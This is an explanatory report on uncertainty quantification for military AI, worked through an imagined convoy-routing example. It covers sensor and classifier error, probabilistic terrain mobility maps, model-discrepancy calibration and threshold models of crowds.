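# Uncertainty quantification for military AI that must work in unforeseen battlefield conditions

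## The problem and the basic ideas

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means measuring how wrong a prediction may be and reporting that with the prediction, for example as a probability, an interval or a set of possible answers. Banks and the nuclear industry have used it for decades. It is harder for military AI, because a single piece of advice can depend on sensors, machine-learned classifiers, models of terrain and of people, and the small computers that run them at the tactical edge. The tactical edge is the vehicles, sensors and handheld devices near the fighting, where power, computing and communications are scarce. Any part of such a system can be wrong, and the system will eventually meet conditions that nobody trained or tested it on. In *Reasoning about Complex and Uncertain Worlds in Physical, Social, and Virtual Realms*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Glaz, Piekarski and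 colleagues (2018) asked how UQ could cover all of these parts together and support sound decisions in battlefield situations that nobody had foreseen.

### A sensor network that advises a convoy

Suppose a supply convoy must choose between a short northern road and a longer southern one, both unpaved. Sensor nodes beside each road record sound and ground vibration, and a classifier on each node classifies passing vehicles by type. A terrain model predicts which stretches will bear a loaded truck, and a planning program uses the vehicle reports and terrain predictions to recommend a route. The example is imaginary, but working versions of the system's parts exist. Kott and Swami (2016), in *The Internet of Battle Things*, described a battlefield full of such connected devices, which sense, communicate and act alongside soldiers. Many later authors use the term "Internet of Battlefield Things".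 Jalaian and Russell, in *Uncertainty Quantification in Internet of Battlefield Things*, define it as the military counterpart of the commercial Internet of Things, one that mixes commercial and military technology.

The first source of error is the sensor. In *SudokuSens*, Wang, Kara and colleagues (2024) built a vehicle-detection node from a seismic sensor, a microphone array and a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Its classifier labels two seconds of data at a time, and wind, background traffic and the vehicle's distance all change that data. In field trials, the researchers scored any vehicle more than 100 feet away as "no vehicle". This convention is reasonable for a trial, but it could mislead a planner who takes "no vehicle" to mean an empty road.

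The classifier adds errors of its own, because it has learned from particular vehicles in particular places. In *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Urban Traffic Monitoring* (2026), researchers trained a vehicle classifier on vibrations in a roadside optical fibre and then applied it at a second site. Accuracy fell by up to 17.72%, to 69.93% at the worst group of sensing points. Accuracy fell much further in *VeV* (2026), where most of the models that recognised activities from vibrations scored between 8% and 33% on a crate absent from their training data, even with the sensors in matching positions. One large model still scored 72.58%. Neither test was military, and the second used a crate rather than a road. The likely cause is that the signal depends on the material between source and sensor as well as on the source itself, which is also true of military vibration sensing.

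The road prediction has a different weak point, soil moisture. The NATO Reference Mobility Model predicts a vehicle's speed from its type, the shape of the terrain, the trees, the soil strength and surface conditions such as snow. Soil strength depends on soil type and moisture, so an uncertain weather forecast makes the predicted speed uncertain, a problem Frankenstein (2016) took up in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Uncertainty in Mobility Modeling and Mission Planning*. A soil specialist quoted in Colorado State University's *Army funds research to improve vehicle mobility* puts the difference between a firm trail and a mud bog at "just a few percentage points of soil moisture". Stevens (2015), in *Use of Satellite Soil Moisture to Estimate Soil Strength*, examined six vehicles at three sites and found that moisture errors could produce very significant errors in predicted mobility, but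 only for certain combinations of vehicle, season and climate. Better maps help only up to a point, because nobody can directly measure some of the soil properties that determine whether a truck sinks in real time, according to *Safety Monitor for Off-Road Planning with Uncertainty Bounded Bekker Costs* (2025).

Even when the ground is firm, a crowd or a roadblock can close a road, and predicting those takes a model of people. Sensor reports can also be lost. *Tactical Edge IoT in Defense and National Security* (2024) describes one arrangement in which devices send their readings to a server at a forward base. If the link fails, the server receives nothing, which looks the same as a quiet road unless the devices also send regular signals to show they are still working. The final recommendation also depends on how many hours of delay somebody decided a blocked road would cause, a figure that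 no sensor supplies.

### The terms, and what they leave out

Six terms recur in every discussion of such a system.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | The single number a decision depends on | Hours of delay on the northern road |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Uncertainty from variation in the world or noise in the data, which more data of the same kind does not remove | Gusts drown out the engine in some recordings and spare others |
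| Epistemic uncertainty | Uncertainty from lack of knowledge about the model or the situation, which the right data could reduce | Nobody has recorded this truck on gravel |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency | Of 100 vehicles labelled "truck" at 80% confidence, about 80 are trucks |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use | The training recordings come from dry ground, and it has rained for a week |
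| Operating envelope | The stated range of conditions for which a system has been designed and tested | Speeds of 5 to 25 mph, within 300 feet, on concrete or gravel |

An example with invented figures shows why calibration matters to the convoy. Taking the northern road delays the convoy by six hours if the road is blocked, while the southern road always adds one hour. If the probability of a blockage in the north is *p*, the expected delay there is 6*p* hours, so the north is better when *p* is below 1/6. The system estimates *p* at 10%, which gives an expected delay of 0.6 hours, and recommends the north. But if roads with an estimated 10% risk are actually blocked 30% of the time, the expected delay is 1.8 hours and the convoy should have gone south. An error of the same size would have done no harm if the system had estimated 50% and the true figure were 70%, because the convoy would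 have gone south either way. The accuracy an estimate needs therefore depends on how close the decision is to the point where the better choice changes.

Calibration is also an average, so a classifier can be calibrated overall but not in particular conditions. Suppose a classifier always states 80% confidence, is right 95% of the time on concrete and 65% of the time on gravel, and meets the two surfaces equally often. It is perfectly calibrated over all its answers, but for a convoy on gravel it is right only 65% of the time while still stating 80% confidence.

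Statisticians can write the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as an equation. Let *y* be the delay, *x* the observed conditions and *θ* the parameters of the model, which the data pin down only partly. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\theta]\big).$$

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the scatter in delay that would remain even if we knew *θ* exactly. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much the predictions differ among the parameter values that the data still allow. More recordings shrink the epistemic term if they are relevant, which they may not be at the tactical edge. *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (2023) defines epistemic uncertainty in that setting as the result of too little relevant, good-quality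 data from the edge.

The equation measures uncertainty only within one family of models. If no model in that family allows for, say, an opponent opening a dam upstream, both terms can be small even when the predicted delay is wrong by a day.

### Three grades of unforeseen scenario

Unforeseen conditions can be divided into three kinds, which differ greatly in difficulty: a new combination of known conditions, a known condition beyond its tested range, and a kind of event that nobody listed. This is a working distinction, and the categories can overlap.

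Wang and colleagues tested a classifier on a vehicle and a site that both appeared in its training data, but never together. They could record only 17 of the 56 possible pairings of eight vehicle types and seven sites. They then tested the classifier on a Ford Mustang driving on a gravel stadium car park. The training data included the Mustang at five other sites, one of them also gravel, and three other vehicles at this car park, but the classifier did poorly. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. With so few recordings, a modern neural network can memorise the pairings in its training data without separating the sound of the car from the sound of the place. In their wider tests, the more advanced classifiers lost accuracy more abruptly as the share of recorded pairings shrank.

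They generated synthetic recordings for the missing pairings, using a neural network that learns how vehicle and site each contribute to the signal, and added a training step that makes the classifier less sensitive to passing disturbances such as wind. This method beat the best alternative by 10.74% to 26.87% in accuracy under the conditions they considered. The advantage disappeared when they removed the Mustang recordings from three sites, because the car then appeared only at sites where no other vehicle had driven and nothing connected it with the rest of the data. So even a new combination is manageable only when its parts overlap with other recorded cases.

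A condition can fall beyond its tested range, as when engineers have tested a road up to a certain soil moisture and the road is now under water. The same researchers also drove the Mustang at a familiar site on a day of strong, shifting wind, and accuracy dropped significantly. That wind was arguably out of range, but the training data already included the Mustang on a windy rooftop, so the case could equally count as a new combination of site and weather, depending on how finely one describes wind.

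An event that nobody listed is hard to illustrate, because any example is one that someone has now thought of. An opponent burying a device that shakes the ground like a passing truck would have been such an event until someone thought of it.

Probability suits new combinations best because testers can check the numbers. They can withhold some pairings, train the classifier on the rest, and measure how often it gets the withheld ones right. Wang and colleagues used this method on three existing data sets. The resulting success rate is a fair estimate for other missing pairings as long as they resemble the withheld ones.

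Beyond the tested range, there are no data, so a probability depends on the assumed shape of a curve. Two terrain models can agree at every tested moisture level but disagree completely about a flooded road. There may be physical reasons to prefer one model, but reporting a range of probabilities is often more honest than reporting a single figure.

The probabilities in a list of outcomes add up to one, so an event missing from the list has probability zero before anyone looks at the data. An analyst can add an entry called "something else" and give it 2%. This is worth doing because it stops the other entries from adding up to certainty, and records of past operations might suggest a rough figure. But nobody can say how long "something else" would delay the convoy, so the 2% can't be used to calculate an expected delay, and nobody can test whether 2% was right for this particular operation.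 Out-of-distribution detection, which flags an input as unlike the training data, can sometimes provide a warning without identifying the event, but it doesn't supply the missing probability.

### What the military setting adds

Military systems face opponents who adapt, lost communications, poor data and mistakes with very serious consequences, all at the same time. Fraud detection also involves opponents who adapt, and emergency services lose their communications too.

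Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, ranks the adversarial nature of the battlefield above every other concern. The enemy will destroy devices, jam their links, feed them misleading information and plant malware on them. Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018), in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, writing about UK defence, add that the enemy may also use AI to carry out the deception. Most of the statistics above assume that the events being predicted do not depend on our own choices, which is true of rain but not of enemy action. The enemy may well ambush a convoy on the northern road because the convoy prefers that road, and then the record of past blockages, gathered while convoys used other routes, is a poor guide to the next one. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things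 on the Battlefield*, note that attackers can fool a trained model in the physical world without inside knowledge of it, and that such attacks are very hard to detect in isolation.

Data are scarce and messy. According to Glaz and colleagues, army organisations hold many data sets, but these are scattered, many lack labels, their formats differ and their quality is often unknown. Newer collections are better but still limited. The vehicle recordings used in *SPAR* (2025) cover six outdoor sites with varied ground and weather over 19 months, but only one site has several vehicles moving at once, as in a convoy.

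A unit can lose communications because the enemy disrupts them or because it chooses to keep radio silence. Civilian systems often send hard cases to a large computer elsewhere. Kott rejects this for the battlefield because interference will limit the use of distant computers, so sensors, small robots and handheld radios have to rely on their own processors and batteries. Some of what Kott wrote in 2018 about the limits of machine learning is out of date, but jamming and battery weight are still problems.

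Pearson and colleagues call combat decisions "high regret" because a wrong one can kill people and cannot be undone. For the convoy, average delay may therefore be the wrong quantity of interest. A route that saves an hour on most days has a low average delay even if the convoy is lost on one day in two hundred.

### The 2018 workshop

The Army Research Laboratory held its meeting on uncertainty quantification (UQ) in the first half of fiscal year 2018. It was one of four meetings that looked 20 to 30 years ahead, each with 30 to 40 invited experts, mainly from universities and industry. In the resulting chapter, Chin, Fields, Knap and Jalaian set the aim of accounting for variability across a whole ensemble of edge computing, physical and social models, machine learning, and augmented autonomy, in which machines act or advise while people keep part of the decision.

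The participants split into three groups. The first, on adversarial disruption, asked whether uncertainty quantification could help a learning system detect and counter an opponent when the system's data are sparse, changing and incomplete. The second, on robust design, asked how to judge the risk of a course of action, including the risk from unlikely events with severe consequences. The third asked what is achievable at the tactical edge, where any method must work within limits on size, weight, power, computation and time, and still convey risk in a form a soldier can use.

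Their recommendations mix specific techniques with broad aims:

- For early gains, combine Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as evidence arrives, with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitation data and another learns to tell it from the real thing. The purpose is to spot anomalies. A companion proposal would use models of how a system normally evolves over time, fitted to data of differing quality, to avoid being misled by deceptive data.
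- Build a framework that runs from data and models to decisions, with uncertainty written into both the goal and the constraints, and compare uncertain outcomes by measures such as the superquantile, or conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in a stated fraction of worst cases.
- Design hardware and software together, continually, around the need to compute uncertainty and communicate it to soldiers.

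The chapter is a research agenda. It contains no experiments and gives no criteria for judging whether its recommendations worked. It states that uncertainty quantification (UQ) has to enter at every level of processing, but that "it is not clear that current UQ methodologies and approaches are suitable" for the whole path from data to decision. Its table of problems lists "dinky, dirty little data" twice.

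They were less careful about trust. They say that repeated simulation and statistical analysis lead to agreed conclusions, and that accumulated uncertainty "will converge toward trust", but it may not. A thousand simulations that share one wrong assumption about the soil will still agree with each other. Even a well-measured uncertainty is sometimes a reason to trust a system less.

A larger difficulty lies in the tools the chapter favours, which include the superquantile and distributionally robust optimization, a way of choosing decisions that allows for errors in the probabilities. According to the chapter, these tools work best when a single objective can readily be put into numbers. Yet it also calls risk-adaptive optimization crucial for unforeseen scenarios, which it describes as cases "where objectives are not readily quantifiable". The convoy's hours of delay can serve as the objective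 for a new pairing of truck and road, but may not if the right question turns out to be whether to send the convoy at all.

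## Uncertainty in physical models

A simulation of a truck on soft ground can be wrong because someone entered the wrong soil moisture or because its equations describe mud badly. Engineers have good methods for handling uncertain inputs, limited mainly by computing time. Faulty equations are harder to deal with because only measurements of real trucks on real ground can reveal them.

### From uncertain inputs to an uncertain delay

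Engineers call it forward propagation when they turn uncertainty about a simulation's inputs into uncertainty about its output. It has four steps:

1. Choose the quantity of interest and list the inputs that are uncertain.
2. Give each input a probability distribution, based on measurements, maps or expert judgement. Inputs that vary together, such as moisture and soil strength, need a joint distribution.
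3. Draw a value for every input, run the simulation and record the result, then repeat many times.
4. Read off what the decision needs from the collected results, such as the average delay or the chance of a delay longer than three hours.

In this invented example, the convoy's northern road has a soft stretch of 12 kilometres, where a truck's speed in kilometres per hour is 60 minus twice the moisture percentage. Moisture is equally likely to be 22%, 25% or 28%, which gives speeds of 16, 10 and 4 km/h and crossing times of 0.75, 1.2 and 3 hours. The average crossing time is 1.65 hours. A planner who used only the average moisture, 25%, would get 1.2 hours, which is more than a quarter too short, because wetter ground adds far more time than drier ground saves.

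Weather services estimate the uncertainty in a forecast by running it dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. In a similar analysis of a roadside vibration sensor, the uncertain inputs might be soil moisture and wind, and the output might be the distance at which the sensor can still detect a truck.

### Four ways to afford the runs

Monte Carlo sampling follows the four steps literally. If the results have standard deviation *σ*, the average of *N* runs has a standard error of *σ*/√*N*, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The formula holds for any number of inputs, which makes Monte Carlo the natural choice when each run is quick. It is poorly suited to estimating the probability of rare events with a slow simulation. If the chance of losing the convoy is one in 200, estimating it to within about 10% of its value takes about 20,000 runs. At an hour each,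 those runs would take more than two years on one machine.

The usual remedy is a surrogate model, a cheap approximation of the simulation. Polynomial chaos, which has nothing to do with chaos theory, builds one as a sum of polynomials in the inputs *ξ*:

$$y(\xi) \approx \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k \Psi_k(\xi).$$

The analyst chooses polynomials Ψ that are uncorrelated under the input distribution and have variance one, apart from the constant first term. The mean of the output is then *c*₀, and its variance is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients. This is very efficient for smooth simulations with few inputs. A cubic approximation has 35 coefficients with four inputs, but 1,771 with twenty and 176,851 with a hundred, and an ordinary fit needs at least one run per coefficient. Methods that keep only the important terms can need fewer runs. Smooth polynomials also fit abrupt changes poorly.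 For example, a truck may move slowly until the soil gives way and then stop suddenly, and the polynomial will overshoot on both sides of that jump.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Used as a surrogate, it keeps only curves that pass through the results of completed runs, and these curves spread apart between the runs. The spread measures the surrogate's error, so the analyst can place the next run where the error is largest. With a handful of inputs, a few dozen to a few hundred runs are often enough. The method works poorly with many inputs or with outputs that jump suddenly, and fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs. Outside the sampled range, its predictions drift back towards the average the analyst assumed.

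Multifidelity estimation combines a few runs of an expensive model *f* with many runs of a cheap one, *g*. The analyst runs both on the same *n* draws of the inputs, then runs the cheap model alone on more draws, *m* in total:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) + a\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(x_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\right].$$

The term in square brackets estimates how unrepresentative the first *n* draws were, and the weight *a* converts that into a correction. With the best weight, the variance is 1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*m*) times that of the *n* slow runs alone, where *r* is the correlation between the two models. If *r* is 0.95 and there are a hundred fast runs for each slow one, the estimate is as precise as if it used about nine times as many slow runs alone. If *r* is 0.5, the variance falls by only a quarter. A fast model that correlates poorly with the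 slow one wastes computation but does not bias the average, provided the weight is fixed beforehand. The method is risky when conditions change, because two models that agree closely on firm ground, where the analyst measured the correlation, can disagree in mud.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a programme called EQUiPS (Enabling Quantification of Uncertainty in Physical Systems) to develop tools that quantify uncertainty from several sources and carry it through a model. At the launch, DARPA (2015) explained that designers of military vehicles and engines cannot tell how far to trust their models, so they rely on repeated testing and redesign, which can add years to development. DARPA's programme page, *EQUiPS*, lists a particular interest in systems where physical processes at different scales interact.

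Two years later DARPA (2017) claimed "a number of seminal advances". The most concrete product in the public accounts is a ship design. According to Space Daily's *Taking the guesswork out of designing extremely complex military systems* (2017), one team was designing a hydrofoil that would exceed 120 knots in calm seas and reach 60 knots in extreme ones, and such designs can have thousands of parameters. Those speeds were predictions for a vessel that had not yet been built. To show that the uncertainty estimates were right, someone would have to build it and find its speeds within the predicted ranges. Unlike a convoy commander, designers can test a prototype before anyone's life depends on it.

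### Maps that show speed at a stated confidence

The NATO Reference Mobility Model normally gives one speed for each patch of ground. NATO now considers it "inherently limited and difficult to adapt" and has written a standard for a Next-Generation model. Any set of tools meets the standard if it combines mapping software, three-dimensional physics and other components to produce maps of probabilistic predictions.

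*Framework of Reliability-Based Stochastic Mobility Map* (2018) set out a way to make such maps, and the slides *Stochastic Mobility Framework for Next Generation NATO Reference Mobility Model* apply it to terrain around Monterey, California. The researchers treated four inputs as uncertain: the slope and the soil's bulk density, cohesive strength (how firmly the grains stick together) and friction angle (how strongly they resist sliding over one another). For the slope, they generated many possible versions of the elevation map.

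Their simulation treats soil as a mass of separate particles and drives a wheeled test vehicle across it. Each batch of runs took five to seven days on Excalibur, an Army Research Laboratory supercomputer, so the researchers could not run the simulation thousands of times for every patch of ground. Instead, they ran several batches in sequence and fitted a Gaussian-process surrogate, which the slides call dynamic kriging. They then applied Monte Carlo sampling to it.

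The last step turns the sampled speeds into a map. For a patch of ground where the attainable speed *V* is uncertain, the speed at reliability *R* is the value *v* for which

$$P(V \ge v) = R.$$

With 1,000 sampled speeds, the speed at 90% reliability is the one that 900 of them equal or exceed. A map drawn for higher reliability therefore shows lower speeds. One map in the slides is labeled "Reliability < 30%", which presumably means that the vehicle would reach the speeds shown less than 30% of the time. A planner who relied on those speeds would usually expect the convoy before it arrived.

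The Army presents the result as a planning tool. Jayakumar, quoted by the US military's media service DVIDS, describes maps of "go" and "no-go" areas that include an estimate of how reliable they are. The approach also computes the best path between two points. DVIDS reports that the scientists spent more than six years building the model and verifying it across terrain types and vehicles.

A planner could still misread these maps. The soil strength in a given place is fixed but unmeasured, so if the soil is weaker than the map-makers assumed, every truck in a convoy meets the same weak soil. A reliability of 90% therefore does not mean that nine trucks in ten will get through. Reliability for a route also differs from reliability for a patch. A route that crosses ten patches, each at 90%, has a 35% chance of meeting the stated speed everywhere if the errors are unrelated, but a 90% chance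 if a single error affects all ten patches.

All four uncertain inputs describe the ground. The stated reliability therefore leaves out any error in the simulation of how a wheel sinks and slips, so the 90% figure holds only if the simulation is right. *Testing Design Optimization for Uncertainty Reduction in Generating Off-Road Mobility Map* treats error in the simulation and error in the terrain and soil maps at separate levels. It then proposes a way to design vehicle tests to reduce the simulation error, which better soil maps cannot correct.

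### When the equations are wrong

Model discrepancy is the gap between a model and reality that remains when the model's parameters have their best values. The standard treatment comes from a 2001 paper by Kennedy and O'Hagan, whose framework the textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* calls canonical. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, give its basic form, which in slightly different symbols is

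$$y(x) = \eta\, s(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon.$$

- *y*(*x*) is a measurement made in conditions *x*, such as a truck's speed on a trial course of known slope.
- *s*(*x*, *θ*) is the simulator's output in those conditions. The parameters *θ* are quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as a constant for how a tyre grips a certain soil.
- *η* is a scale factor. It would be 0.9 if real speeds were 10% below the simulated ones everywhere.
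- *δ*(*x*) is the model discrepancy. It depends on the conditions, and might be close to zero on firm ground and large in mud.
- *ε* is random measurement noise.

Statisticians call estimating *θ* from measurements "calibration", but this report has already used that word for the agreement between confidence and frequency, so this section uses "fitting" instead. Kennedy and O'Hagan fitted *θ* and *δ* together, assuming beforehand that *δ* was a smooth curve drawn from a Gaussian process, typically one that averages zero. The chapter also describes an alternative called history matching, in which the analyst discards parameter values that put the simulator's output implausibly far from the measurements.

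Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, showed why the discrepancy term matters with an imaginary "simple machine" that converts effort *x* into work. The simulator is a straight line, *βx*, where *β* is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of *β* is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction and delivers 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the following estimates of *β*, with standard deviations in brackets, from fitting the line without a discrepancy term.

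| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations from 0.1 to 4, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate runs from 0.547 to 0.595, and the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate. More data make this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. The one estimate close to the true value, 0.656, is close by luck, since unlimited data from the same range give 0.605. The estimate also depends on where the observations lie, because friction takes a larger share of the work at high effort. In practice, if trials on two kinds of ground give clearly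 different values for what should be a single constant, the equations are probably wrong.

When O'Hagan added a zero-mean Gaussian process for *δ*, the interval for *β* became much wider and no longer grew more misleading with more data, though the estimate still missed 0.65. Predictions of the machine's work within the observed range were good and improved with more data. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) also found, by mathematical analysis, that the approach can give unreasonable parameter values but predicts the physical response more robustly.

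The method can predict well without finding the true value of *β* because the data determine only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy. For any value of *β*, some curve *δ*(*x*) makes that sum match reality exactly. A low efficiency with a positive discrepancy fits as well as a high efficiency with a negative one, even with unlimited data, and only prior knowledge can distinguish between them.

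### Beyond the range of the data

The choice between those explanations hardly matters inside the tested range, but each leads to a different prediction outside it. O'Hagan fitted a line to 91 observations at efforts from 0.1 to 4. At an effort of 6, the line predicts 3.43 units of work with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the machine delivers 3.0.

Adding the Gaussian process doesn't fix this. Far from the data, a discrepancy that averages zero returns to zero, so the prediction returns to the fitted straight line. But the true discrepancy, measured from the line with the correct slope, grows in size from −0.43 at an effort of 4 to −0.9 at 6 and −6.5 at 20. O'Hagan found the prediction at 6 acceptable, with a wide interval, but predictions at higher efforts were worse, and more observations below 4 did not help.

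In his other example, an object warms up in a hot medium and later cools. The model uses a slightly wrong cooling formula and has no discrepancy term. Fitted to data from the first part of the warming, it predicted a peak temperature of 19.42, with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the true peak was 12.17.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after they built realistic knowledge of friction into the discrepancy. They required the discrepancy to be zero with zero slope at zero effort, and to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. O'Hagan warns that extrapolation needs still better knowledge, because the analyst must also know how the discrepancy behaves where there are no data. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) makes the more general point that every fitting method needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy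 to estimate the parameters accurately.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) uses a falling-ball example to show how much an estimate improves with knowledge of the model's error. The example estimates gravity, whose true value is set at 10 metres per second squared, from a one-second fall, using a formula that leaves out air resistance. The best-fitting value is 7.41. If the analyst assumes that the discrepancy between the formula and reality averages zero over the whole second, the estimate is 7.755. Assuming this only for the first half-second, when the ball is slow and drag is small, raises it to 8.941. The estimate reaches 10 only if the analyst enters the exact average discrepancy, which in practice nobody would know.

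For vehicles, the equivalent knowledge might be that softer ground never makes a truck faster. Engineers have this kind of knowledge but must apply it carefully, because wetter ground is not always softer. Damp sand, for example, bears a load better than dry sand. More varied measurements also help. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends fitting several outputs or operating conditions at once, which makes it easier to tell a wrong parameter from a wrong equation. In a truck trial, that could mean recording wheel sinkage and slip as well as speed.

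Physics-informed learning fits a flexible statistical model, often a neural network, while pushing it to obey known physical equations. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) builds the equations into a Gaussian process and keeps a separate discrepancy term. Where there are no data, the predictions depend mostly on the built-in physics, so the intervals can be trusted there only if the physics still holds or the discrepancy term allows for its failure. For example, the drag-free formula with the best-fitting gravity of 7.41 predicts that a ball dropped from a greater height would be moving at 23 metres per second after three seconds, but drag would keep its speed from ever exceeding about 7.

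Li and Xiong's 2026 paper has the most encouraging recent evidence on extrapolation. Their method splits the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part caused by using the wrong value, and adds a term for curvature. In a simulated example with a true parameter of 2.5 and 61 observations, the Kennedy–O'Hagan method had a typical error of 0.54, barely better than a random guess within the allowed range, while the new method had a typical error of 0.01. Outside the fitted range, the new method's predictions also stayed closer to the true curve than those of the one other method they tried there, but this is weaker evidence than showing that its prediction intervals contain the truth as often as they should.

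The test was favourable to the method. The true value lies exactly midway between the search limits of 1.5 and 3.5, as it does in the next two examples, so a method biased towards the middle would also have scored well. The true discrepancy is also a wave that stays the same size everywhere, unlike the friction losses in the simple machine. The paper also reports accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip-making, at temperatures far above those in the data. This real application is a harder test, but a mirror is manufactured, with a known composition, while the soil under a road can change within a few hundred metres.

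## Uncertainty in models of people, crowds and opponents

Suppose the convoy's northern road passes through a town where people angry about fuel prices might block it. To estimate that risk, the planning program needs a model of how crowds behave, but social scientists have no agreed equations for crowds. Nor can anyone test a model of a protest the way engineers can test a terrain model, by driving a truck into the mud to see whether it sinks.

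### How social models differ from physical ones

Another of the 2018 Army Research Laboratory meetings dealt with crowds and populations. In their chapter of the report by Glaz and colleagues, Troyer and Khooshabehadeh wrote that researchers could not objectively measure a crowd's change from peaceful to violent protest and had no causal model that could predict such changes across cultures. Adding up individuals' motives rarely predicts what a crowd will do, because a crowd does not necessarily do what most of its members favour.

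The participants also criticised the usual statistical methods for assuming that behaviour follows a bell curve, that observations are independent and that groups change gradually. People in crowds influence one another, and a group can turn violent suddenly. The data are skewed too, because dramatic events attract more reporting than peaceful ones. Suppose one protest in 50 blocks the road, and the press covers every blockage but only a tenth of the peaceful protests. A model trained on press reports would then estimate the risk at 17% instead of 2%. In the earlier example, the convoy should go south once the risk exceeds one in six (16.7%), so this error alone would wrongly send it south.

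Even an accurate measurement can mean different things in different places. Water and electricity use can reveal changes in a population, but in some regions the state regularly cuts the supply and people adapt. An abrupt, unexpected cut can lead to mass uprisings. According to the chapter, nobody knows where the tipping points lie or how they depend on local institutions and culture.

The sizes of violent events are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tested a forecasting method on data in which 77 countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times the combined 17,427 in Israel and Palestine, which came next. An average of such data depends mostly on whether it includes the largest wars, so data from calm years is a poor guide to violent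 ones.

Unlike terrain, people also react to predictions. Suppose a commander sends a patrol to the town whenever the forecast risk of a blockage is above 30%, and the patrol cuts the true risk from 50% to 10%. A forecast of 50% is then too high because the commander sends the patrol, and a forecast of 10% is too low because he doesn't. No single forecast can be right. The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving two figures, 10% with a patrol and 50% without, but this requires knowing the patrol's effect, which is harder than knowing how often roads get blocked.

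Some participants at the 2018 meeting favoured models borrowed from other sciences, including fluid dynamics, epidemiology and the study of animal swarms. Others replied that such models may fit a particular data set, but that "validation seemed missing from the normal research cycle". A good fit shows only that a model can reproduce past events, which can be of very little use when modelling crowds.

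### A crowd of 100

In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model of collective action, each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins next, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are taking part.

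If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, one person still starts, but nobody else is willing to join a lone participant, so the crowd stays at one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who saw only the two outcomes would probably conclude that the crowds contained very different people.

A model can therefore describe individuals well and still get the crowd wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates all 100 thresholds, and each estimate has a 99% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being one too low. Everyone joins only if all the estimates are right, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Otherwise the process stops at the first person whose threshold the analyst underestimated, leaving anywhere from 0 to 99 participants.

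More generally, let *F*(*r*) be the number of people with a threshold of *r* or less. The crowd grows from zero until it reaches the smallest size at which

$$F(r) = r.$$

A small change in *F* can remove that stopping point. Suppose the thresholds, measured as percentages of a large crowd, follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about 4% of the crowd takes part. If it is 13, almost everyone does. A survey of 100 residents would estimate the standard deviation with a typical error of about 0.9, so it could not reliably distinguish 12 from 13.

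Past outcomes aren't enough to determine a crowd's thresholds either. If everyone joined at the last ten gatherings, the thresholds might be evenly spaced, or everyone might have a threshold of zero. Losing one person would barely affect a crowd in which everyone's threshold is zero, but it could stop the evenly spaced crowd almost at once.

A forecast for a finely balanced crowd should have two peaks, one where almost nobody joins and one where almost everybody does. The average, perhaps 50 people, hardly ever occurs. The convoy's planner therefore needs the probability that the crowd will be large enough to block the road, rather than its expected size. Many real crowds are less finely balanced. A town where nearly everyone has a low threshold, or nearly everyone has a high one, is much easier to predict. The model also ignores friendships, the police and who can see whom.

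### Simulated societies with known rules

In a real town, nobody can look up the thresholds to check an analyst's work. DARPA (2017) therefore announced a programme called Ground Truth, in which researchers would build plausible simulated societies, write the causal rules themselves, and use these societies to test social science methods.

Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), in *Does big data serve policy?*, describe the experiment from the perspective of the scientists being tested. Teams collected data on four simulated worlds whose causal structure the organisers kept hidden. They then tried to work out that structure, predict what would happen next and prescribe policies that would bring about a desired outcome. The programme ran three rounds of tests, with worlds of varying complexity. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* explains that teams could run experiments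 and ask questions much as they would in a real society, and the organisers could check the answers against the known rules.

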